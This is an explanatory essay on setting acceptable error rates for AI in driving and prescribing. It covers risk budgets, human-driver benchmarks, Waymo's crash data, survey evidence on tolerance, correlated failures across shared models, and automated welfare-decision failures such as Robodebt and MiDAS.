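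The UN rules are closer to aviation's approach to software than to its one-in-a-billion failure rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the manufacturer's argument for safety and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposed text for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison with a human driver, without presuming that any method is better than another. In October the Netherlands proposed going further for AI in vehicles generally, by controlling how companies develop and maintain their models and not requiring new approval for each update, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

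This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months. It also lets two manufacturers satisfy the same rule with different error rates, and a regulator would struggle to explain to the public which was right.

### Dividing a limit for a prescribing system

The same division is possible for the system that writes a million prescriptions a day for ten million patients. (The figures are again invented.) Suppose a regulator lets the service add at most 1 in a million to each patient's yearly risk of death. That allows ten deaths a year. The regulator reserves five for causes outside the software, such as wrong medical records and mistakes at the pharmacy, and the operator divides the other five equally among types of software mistake:

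| Mistake | Deaths allowed a year | Share of mistakes that kill | Mistakes allowed a year | Prescriptions a year where it could happen | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an allergy | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 365,000 | 1 in 3,650 |
| Missing a dangerous drug combination | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.3 million | 1 in 7,300 |
| Overlooking kidney disease | 1 | 1 in 500 | 500 | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
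| Prescribing ten times the right dose | 1 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 365 million | 1 in 7.3 million |
| Mistakes that nobody has listed | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The same allowance of one death leads to error rates that differ by a factor of 2,000, so a single error rate for the whole system would be far too strict for some mistakes or far too lax for others. The equal shares are also arbitrary, as they were in aviation. If overdoses are cheaper to prevent than missed allergies, the operator could save more lives for the same money by allowing fewer deaths from overdoses and fewer in total.

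Concentrated risk is a problem here too. If only 100,000 of the patients have a relevant allergy, one death a year among them puts each one's average risk at ten times the individual limit. To stay within that limit, the system could miss no more than 1 allergy in 36,500.

The last row of the table reserves one death a year for unlisted mistakes. Aircraft engineers may have started with an arbitrary 100 failure conditions, but they then go through the aircraft function by function and list the conditions that could really occur. A prescribing model has to deal with almost any combination of illnesses, drugs and doctors' notes, so nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. Before release, the operator can't tell whether unlisted mistakes will cause 0.1 deaths a year or 50. An operator that uses such a reserve therefore needs a way to detect unexpected deaths and a rule for when to withdraw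 the system.

The calculation can be even further off if the parts do not fail independently. Suppose the model prescribes a tenfold overdose in 1 in 3,000 prescriptions, and a second model that checks the doses misses 1 in 3,000 of these errors. If the failures are independent, 1 overdose in 9 million prescriptions gets through, which meets the limit. But if both models were trained on records with the same misplaced decimal points, the second might miss 1 in 10 of the first one's errors. Then 1 in 30,000 gets through, which is about 12,000 overdoses and 240 deaths a year. JRC allows carmakers to split a risk criterion in this way only if the system's design gives the parts a degree of statistical independence. Different names or manufacturers would not establish that two AI models have this independence.

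The division also assumes that the error rate is a property of the machine, which is roughly true of a pump. A model can make bad judgements without malfunctioning, and how often it does so depends on the cases it handles. Suppose the prescribing system misses an allergy only when a doctor has typed it into the notes instead of ticking a box. In a hospital where doctors do this for 1 allergy in 5,000, the system meets the limit of 1 in 3,650. In a hospital where they do it for 1 in 500, the same software's error rate is about seven times the limit.

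Carmakers treat the two kinds of hazard separately. Johnsen and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that work as built but misread a situation or follow an incomplete specification. JRC regards the methods for hardware and electronic failures as well established. It warns that simply adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions for misjudgements, which tend to occur in rare and unusual conditions.

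Aviation never solved this problem for human judgement either. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. It asks instead whether a crew would notice a fault and have time to respond. An AI system that drives or prescribes medication does work comparable to the crew's, which regulators left out of their probability calculations.

The FAA's treatment of emergency exits and lighting may be a better example to follow. The FAA exempts some of this equipment from the probability rules, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The operator of a prescribing system could add a short conventional program that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum. The program would stop the worst overdoses whatever led the model to prescribe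 them, and engineers could test it thoroughly. It is harder to write a fixed rule that stops the system from prescribing a drug when the patient's allergy to it is buried in a doctor's notes, so the operator would have to measure the rate of that mistake separately in each hospital.

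## Human performance as the standard

A regulator can tolerate a machine that errs no more often than the driver or doctor it replaces, instead of deriving a failure rate from a limit on deaths. This is the GAMAB rule applied to human work. The driving version goes back to a German government ethics commission, which called for "a positive balance of risks" in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the German car industry has used this as its main guide ever since.

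As an equation, the human benchmark is

highest error rate for the machine = human error rate × (1 − required improvement)

If the required improvement is zero, the machine only has to match people, and if it is 0.8, the machine has to make 80 per cent fewer errors than they do. Setting the standard also requires deciding which people to measure, and where.

### Which people to measure

The average driver's crash rate includes trips that people make drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, therefore estimated how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious "model" driver crashes. He used a study that recorded over 3,500 American drivers with cameras and sensors in their cars. Model driving made up about 18.7 per cent of their driving but only 12.3 per cent of their crashes, so its crash rate was about two-thirds of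 the average.

The table compares this standard with some others that Goodall collected. The two strictest come from a survey in China by Liu and colleagues. The last column starts from about 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States and assumes that deaths fall in proportion to crashes.

| Standard | Crashes per 100 million miles | Deaths a year if all American traffic just met it |
|---|---|---|
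| Average driver | 2,020 | 40,000 |
| 20 per cent better than average | 1,616 | 32,000 |
| Model driver | 1,347 | 26,700 |
| 80 per cent better than average | 404 | 8,000 |
| 99 per cent better than average | 20 | 400 |

Using the model driver rather than the average driver as the standard makes a difference of 13,300 deaths a year. The real difference could be larger, because the recorded crashes include bumps that did no damage. Sobriety alone lowered the crash rate in these data by only 0.5 per cent, but alcohol probably matters more in fatal crashes.

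Crash records can't identify the best human driver, the standard some people want machines to meet. Goodall points out that many people never crash in their lives, so a car that had to match the safest 1 per cent of drivers might not be allowed even one crash.

People also drive better with help from machines. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that kills 10 per cent fewer people than average, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. People driving the same cars would kill even fewer, so the computer driver makes these cars more dangerous even though the fleet is safer than the average driver.

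A car's death rate depends as much on where it drives as on how well it drives. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the state's turnpike. A company whose cars used only the turnpike could probably have twice the death rate of human drivers there and still beat the state average.

The benchmark can differ for people inside and outside the vehicle. American buses have 0.015 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, against 0.28 for cars, so a driverless taxi as safe as a bus would be much safer for its passengers than a car. But per mile driven, buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do.

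### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the standard by which courts already judge human drivers. The second is that British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted machines to be safer than people in general, but they agreed on little else. The government's draft principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), require safety equal to that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level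 the Act allows. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one would go beyond the planned United Nations rules and delay the safety benefits.

The department also decided against a numerical target. Driverless fleets in Britain are too small to provide reliable statistics, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and crash figures become available only after a minister has authorised the vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If Goodall's American figures are a guide, such drivers have about a third fewer crashes than average.

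The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, but good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee a low crash rate. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars might have no identifiable fault, yet the roads could become more dangerous because most human drivers are older and safer. Ministers must report on the fleet's performance every year, so they would eventually notice, but only after the additional crashes had happened.

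### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. Its latest results, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, and include every crash regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent confidence interval |
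|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming that crashes are independent random events and that the human rate is known exactly. They show how far chance alone could have moved the result. Even at the lower ends of the intervals, Waymo's cars do far better than the average driver.

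Waymo's cars also meet some stricter versions of the human benchmark. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. If model drivers have a third fewer injury crashes than average, their rate is about 2.5, and Waymo's is 73 per cent lower. A standard of 80 per cent better than average would allow 0.75. Waymo meets it overall but not in Phoenix, where it is 71 per cent better, or in Los Angeles, where it is 65 per cent better. A standard of 99 per cent better would allow 0.04, and Waymo's rate is about 18 times that.

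Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A rule that autonomous cars must match local drivers would therefore tolerate more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. Waymo's cars also have fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, but the difference is much smaller (0.56 per million miles, against 0.67 in San Francisco). A regulator who wants to protect people equally in both cities would need to add a fixed limit.

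Newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25 million miles, comparing Waymo's taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The taxis still had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo states itself:

- The human injury rate includes a correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82.
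- Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it. If two more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 91 per cent.
- The data exclude freeways and do not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- The totals combine many versions of the software, so they do not give the crash rate of the current one. They also include journeys on which a remote human agent advised the car.
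- There is no separate figure for deaths. At the average American rate, about three people would have died over this distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo says it uses separate criteria, not these results, to decide before releasing each version of the software whether its cars are safe enough.

### A medical comparison

In medicine, AI usually works alongside a doctor, so the relevant benchmark may be their combined performance. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist misses 10 of every 100 cancers on X-rays and an AI system misses 8, but only 2 are missed by both. The AI misses fewer cancers than the radiologist, so it passes the simple test. But if a hospital already has the radiologist look again at everything the AI flags, switching to the AI alone could raise the number of missed cancers from 2 to 8 per 100.

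The pair also produces more false alarms, and doctors may not tolerate them. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes a British hospital service that used AI to decide which chest X-rays radiologists should read first. Before using it, radiologists and radiographers expected too many false alarms but said they would accept some because they preferred them to missed cancers. Afterward, few of them found the number acceptable. Some radiologists also worried that colleagues would read less carefully when the software had flagged nothing. If that happened, the pair would miss more cancers than the invented example suggests.

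### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can cost lives if it keeps a useful machine off the road. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model to estimate how many. Both worked at RAND, an American research organisation. A user of the model enters assumptions about how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them, and the model calculates road deaths with and without them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the results:

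| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10 per cent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90 per cent better | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars cover 80 per cent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 scenarios for the release of self-driving cars. Early release saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long run, and in most of them over the short run.

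Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" (Medical Xpress, 2017). Kalra and Groves state that their model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, so the results are only as good as the assumptions users enter.

If self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver covered 1 per cent of American miles, they would save about 40 of the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. If they were 90 per cent safer and covered 80 per cent of miles, they would save 28,800. Almost all the benefit comes late, once the cars are much safer and widely used. Releasing them a year earlier would therefore save many lives if it brought wide use forward by a year, but very few otherwise.

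By the same calculation, if early crashes frightened the public and delayed adoption by a year, about 28,800 lives would eventually be lost, as many as the first cars would save in 720 years at their initial rate. Kalra acknowledged this risk and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

RAND's comparison also assumes that a strict standard delays the cars by 20 years, partly because they need many miles on real roads to improve. Waymo's experience counts against this assumption. By 2026 it had cut injury crashes on city streets by about 80 per cent with its own fleet of taxis, without first selling millions of mediocre cars to the public. Waymo did need public roads, so a ban until the cars were perfect would have held back this improvement. But a regulator could have allowed a small fleet and required a large improvement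 before wide release, probably with a delay much shorter than 20 years.

Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company. According to RAND, neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

### Fewer victims but different ones

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, objects that a lower average death rate can hide new victims. He imagines that driverless cars replace all others in the United States and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the dead is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, killed by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, but argues that the public wouldn't accept it even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

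According to Koopman, the industry's defenders answer that the public unreasonably expects perfection and would blame the cars for 10,000 deaths without crediting them for the lives saved. He calls this a deflection because people can reasonably object to a large increase in child deaths. Human drivers kill fewer than 10,000 pedestrians of all ages each year.

A better reply is that banning the cars would kill 30,000 more people a year, including some children. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't justify leaving the cars as they are. Deaths that all follow one pattern are unusually easy to prevent. ALARP would require the operators to keep the cars out of school zones or limit their speed there, which would save most of the children and lose little of the benefit.

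Koopman would require an automated vehicle to be no worse than comparable human drivers overall, to put no identifiable group of road users at substantially greater risk, to obey the rules of the road, and to do nothing for which a human driver could lose a licence. Good performance on one requirement couldn't make up for failure on another. Britain's draft principles contain one such requirement, that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group".

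Limits for groups can cause false alarms if the groups are very small. Suppose that human drivers kill an average of one member of some group each year, and machines kill an average of one every two years. In any given year, machines have a 9 per cent chance of killing two or more members of that group. With 100 such groups, about nine would seem at least twice as badly off as before, although every group is safer. A regulator should therefore name the groups in advance and wait for enough data on each.

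Waymo's figures don't suggest that its cars have shifted risk to people outside them. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. But the published results don't separate children from adults, so they can't rule out the kind of pattern that worries Koopman.

### What people say they would tolerate

Most surveys find that people demand more of machines than of each other. Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what road death rate they would accept. Some answered for human drivers and others for automated vehicles. According to Goodall, half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated vehicles, a limit seven times stricter.

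Liu and colleagues concluded that self-driving vehicles would be tolerable if they were 75 to 80 per cent safer than human drivers, and broadly acceptable if they were 99 per cent safer. But the figure they gave participants for American road deaths was about a quarter of the true rate. Relative to that figure, participants wanted self-driving vehicles to be 90 per cent safer and human drivers to be 27 per cent safer. Some of their strictness towards self-driving vehicles therefore came from wanting all driving to be safer.

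British results are less extreme. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey of 1,000 people in December 2024. Only 3.7 per cent would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. That rose to 36.8 per cent if it was equally safe, 56.5 per cent if it was slightly safer, and about 75 per cent if it was much safer. These answers are about personal use, and someone who would never use a driverless car may still be content for others to do so. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 per cent instead of leaving them unchanged.

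The British government also held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The participants were not a representative sample, but they had time to question experts and change their minds. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that most rejected the average driver as a standard, and accepted the careful and competent driver only once they understood that this meant someone better than average. A few wanted machines to be better than the top 5 per cent of drivers. One participant, by contrast, argued that people don't ban all human drivers after one accident, so they should give machines the same chance.

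*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern among staff in a Danish radiology department, who were asked about reading X-rays for knee arthritis. On average, 44 respondents would accept errors in 11.3 per cent of readings by humans but only 6.8 per cent of readings by AI. These averages exclude a 45th respondent, treated as an outlier, who would accept 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that response narrows the gap, with averages of 11.7 per cent for humans and 8.4 per cent for AI.

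In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1 per cent of respondents wanted AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1 per cent wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis. The higher demand makes sense even though a doctor is there to correct the second kind of tool, because a specialist has less to gain from a tool that is no better than they are.

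*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a study in which people with this eye condition ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. It mattered little whether a human or an AI made the decision, or whether the checker was human. Some wrote comments opposing any use of AI, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect that view. People may therefore sound more hostile to AI when asked about it directly than their choices suggest.

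### Bias or good reason

Overconfidence explains some of the stricter demand. Nees (2019) asked 504 people online to rank their own driving, and 81 per cent thought they were safer than the median driver. Goodall reports that the typical participant claimed to be safer than 74 per cent of drivers and wanted a driverless car to rank almost nine percentage points higher. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median, so many of these people would have refused a machine that drives better than they do.

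Most drivers can be safer than the mean. If nine drivers have one crash each and the tenth has eleven, the mean is two crashes, and nine of the ten do better than that. A machine that matched the mean would double the risk for those nine.

Control provides a similar reason. By Goodall's figures, someone who always drives sober and attentively would have about 50 per cent more crashes in a car that only matched the average driver. That person is right to demand a safer car than that before giving up control. The argument doesn't apply to pedestrians, who can't choose how other people drive and are no worse off if an average machine replaces an average driver.

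People also underestimate how dangerous human drivers are. In Suraci's survey, 92 per cent of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711. A machine would have to be about 62 per cent safer than real drivers to match the drivers the average respondent imagined. This part of the stricter demand comes from a factual mistake that better information might correct.

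In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women in Sweden were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a breast cancer, because they felt that people naturally make mistakes but technology should not. A missed cancer is equally dangerous whether a radiologist or an AI misses it, so a patient who chose a less accurate radiologist over an AI for this reason would be harming herself.

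Society still has good reason to press the maker of a machine harder than a tired radiologist. A hospital can do only so much about tiredness, but a correction to the software protects every patient at once. That justifies requiring steady improvement after release, but not keeping a machine out of use while it already makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

Two of the Swedish women also feared that an AI system's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers.

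## One model making the same error many times

The Swedish women's worry has a sound basis. Two radiologists who each miss 10 cancers in 100 will mostly miss different ones, because they trained in different places and tire at different times, so a second reading catches most of what the first one missed. If a hospital runs the same AI model twice on the same X-rays, the second run misses almost the same 10 cancers. Every hospital that uses the model will miss that kind of cancer, even if there are a thousand of them.

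Many people can make the same error too. Doctors who learned a wrong dose from the same textbook will keep prescribing it until somebody corrects the book. But some will notice their patients getting worse and change the dose, while every copy of a model keeps making the mistake.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many units fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into two parts. The root cause is the mistake, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms. The coupling factor is whatever exposes many units to it, such as a shared location, a shared maintenance crew or the same software. An operator can reduce the danger by preventing mistakes or giving the units less in common.

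The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on this. Beta (β) is the share of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause and hit every unit at once. If two units each fail with probability p, and an accident happens only when both fail,

chance of an accident ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared ones. If each unit fails 1 time in 1,000, the results are:

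| β | Chance that both units fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100 per cent (identical failures) | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a β of 1 per cent makes the accident 11 times more likely than it would be if the units failed independently. Adding a third unit barely helps, because a shared fault disables that unit too. At a β of 10 per cent, the third unit lowers the chance of an accident only from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000.

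IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. The resulting estimates range from 0.5 to 5 per cent for signal-processing units and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary. These ranges are far too low for copies of one AI model, which will nearly always make the same mistake when given the same input.

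The staff of the American nuclear regulator faced a similar problem with digital safety systems. NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022) warned that one software error could disable identical systems at once, and that there was too little experience to estimate the probability with confidence. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not approve a calculation that lowered the probability of such a failure because of better design. If the failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and no other safeguard was adequate, the plant would need a different kind of backup, unlikely to share the fault.

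### A thousand hospitals

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals runs a prescribing tool with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fault that kills 10 of its patients. If the tools fail independently, a fault occurs somewhere in the country once every 10 years on average and kills 10 patients. If all the hospitals run the same model, a fault occurs once every 10,000 years on average and kills 10,000 patients. The expected toll is one death a year in both cases.

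The British line limits the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths to 0.01/N. It tolerates an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and each hospital passes when judged separately. It tolerates an accident with 10,000 or more deaths only once in a million years, and the shared model would cause one every 10,000 years, which is 100 times the limit.

This comparison judges the hospitals one at a time but the shared model as a whole. If a regulator also treats the independent tools as a single national system, the result changes:

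| What the regulator judges | Deaths per accident | Yearly frequency | Compared with British limit (0.01/N) | Compared with Dutch limit (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the limit | 10 times the limit |
| 1,000 independent tools together | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 times the limit | 10,000 times the limit |
| One shared model | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times the limit | 10 million times the limit |

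As national systems, both arrangements exceed the British line by the same factor, because that line lowers the limit only in proportion to the number of deaths. The steeper Dutch line is stricter on the shared model by a further factor of 1,000, because that model's accidents are larger. Both results apply the lines well beyond the plants for which regulators drew them.

The most sensible unit is probably everything one fault can affect, which means a single hospital for each independent tool and all 1,000 hospitals for the shared model. A regulator who chose this unit and the British line would allow the independent tools and forbid the shared model, although both kill the same number of people on average. The choice of unit alone doesn't justify that difference, so the regulator would also need one of the arguments for giving disasters extra weight.

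Many real arrangements lie between the two extremes. If 10 per cent of each tool's faults come from a component that all the hospitals share, a fault that kills 10,000 happens once in 100,000 years. That is still 10 times as often as the British line allows. The shared percentage, β, would have to be 1 per cent or lower to meet it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Hospitals could lower β by buying from different developers, but only if the developers' models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures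 were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, their errors may therefore become more similar, even though they make fewer of them.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Good models will also agree on a correct answer that the answer key mistakenly marks as wrong. More generally, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one expects of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of easy questions wrong and 55 per cent of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model then errs on 30 per cent overall. Even if the models have nothing in common except the questions, both will err on about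 15 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if all the questions were equally hard.

This matters to someone who wants to know why models agree, but it matters less to a patient. If a case is hard for both the prescribing model and the model that checks it, the patient is in danger whatever the reason.

Newer experiments also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents. Even when the agents ran on models from different vendors and never saw each other's output, the odds that one would fail were about 18 times as high if the other had failed. *Inferred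 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that a difference in company or architecture is weak evidence that models fail independently, and that an audit should measure how the models behave.

People share errors too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous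 parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases. In the beta-factor model, the ratio of 131 to 387 corresponds to a β of about a third, far above the 1 per cent that the hospitals would need.

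Shared errors are not inevitable, however. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model never failed, the middle one failed 7 times and the worst 30 times. A majority vote failed only once, whereas about three failures would be expected if the two weaker models failed independently. The test was too small to establish much about β, but it does show that two weak models can outvote a good one. A hospital with one clearly better model may do best to use that model and check it some other way.

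### When everyone uses the same judge

A shared model can also cause harm without a sudden disaster. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They imagined two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. They proved that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can be more accurate than human evaluators and attractive to each firm, yet lead to worse hiring overall when both firms use it.

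Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. (The figures follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings.) Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both switch, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent. The firm that hires second must now take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator might have picked the best candidate after the first firm missed them.

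The loss is small here, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and questions whether monoculture is a grave risk there. The result also depends on competition for the same candidates. Hospitals don't compete for the right dose, so this particular argument doesn't apply to prescribing.

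*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the people whom every decision-maker fails. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 1 applicant in 10, and their errors are independent, all three wrongly refuse 1 applicant in 1,000. If they share a model, all three wrongly refuse 1 in 10. The paper measures this effect by dividing the actual share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if errors were independent. In this example, the result is 100.

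They then trained groups of models on credit and census data. Models trained on exactly the same examples generally made errors about the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. Average accuracy was almost identical in both cases, so a regulator who checked only each model's error rate would have seen almost no difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a standard test for racial bias could miss it too. Building on the same large pre-trained model gave mixed results, and with photographs it made the errors overlap less than training from scratch did.

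Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 firms, where each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its language model ranked highest. Even when every firm picked its model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interview in the simulation may have been unsuitable for the job.

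Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that exclusion from interviews matters little unless it changes who gets a job. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, 10 people end up without a job however many algorithms the firms use. This is a good answer for hiring but not for welfare, where everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money and wrongly refusing one family doesn't open a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each decision-maker applies a fixed threshold, a person is more likely to pass at least one when the algorithms differ.

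### Robodebt, Michigan and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of welfare cases. The scheme aimed to recover overpaid benefits and relied heavily on income averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, lost the job and lawfully claimed benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging treats that income as A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so the person appears to have earned money while on benefits and to owe a debt.

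According to *Accountability and justice*, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. It later reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that about A$112 million in settlement payments went out in 2022, and that in June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

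The mistake was in the rule that officials had chosen, so a second program written by another team to follow the same rule would have repeated it. A single clerk who misunderstood how to assess income would have harmed only the people whose cases he or she handled.

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud, also by following programmed rules. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which nobody had appealed:

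| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier review of some of the cases had found an error rate of 93 per cent, but the lower figure from the full review is the better one to use. In most of the reversed cases, the system had found a real overpayment but wrongly called it fraud, because the person had not intended to cheat. In others, the agency had treated wages that an employer reported for a whole quarter as if the person had earned them while claiming benefits, much as Robodebt did.

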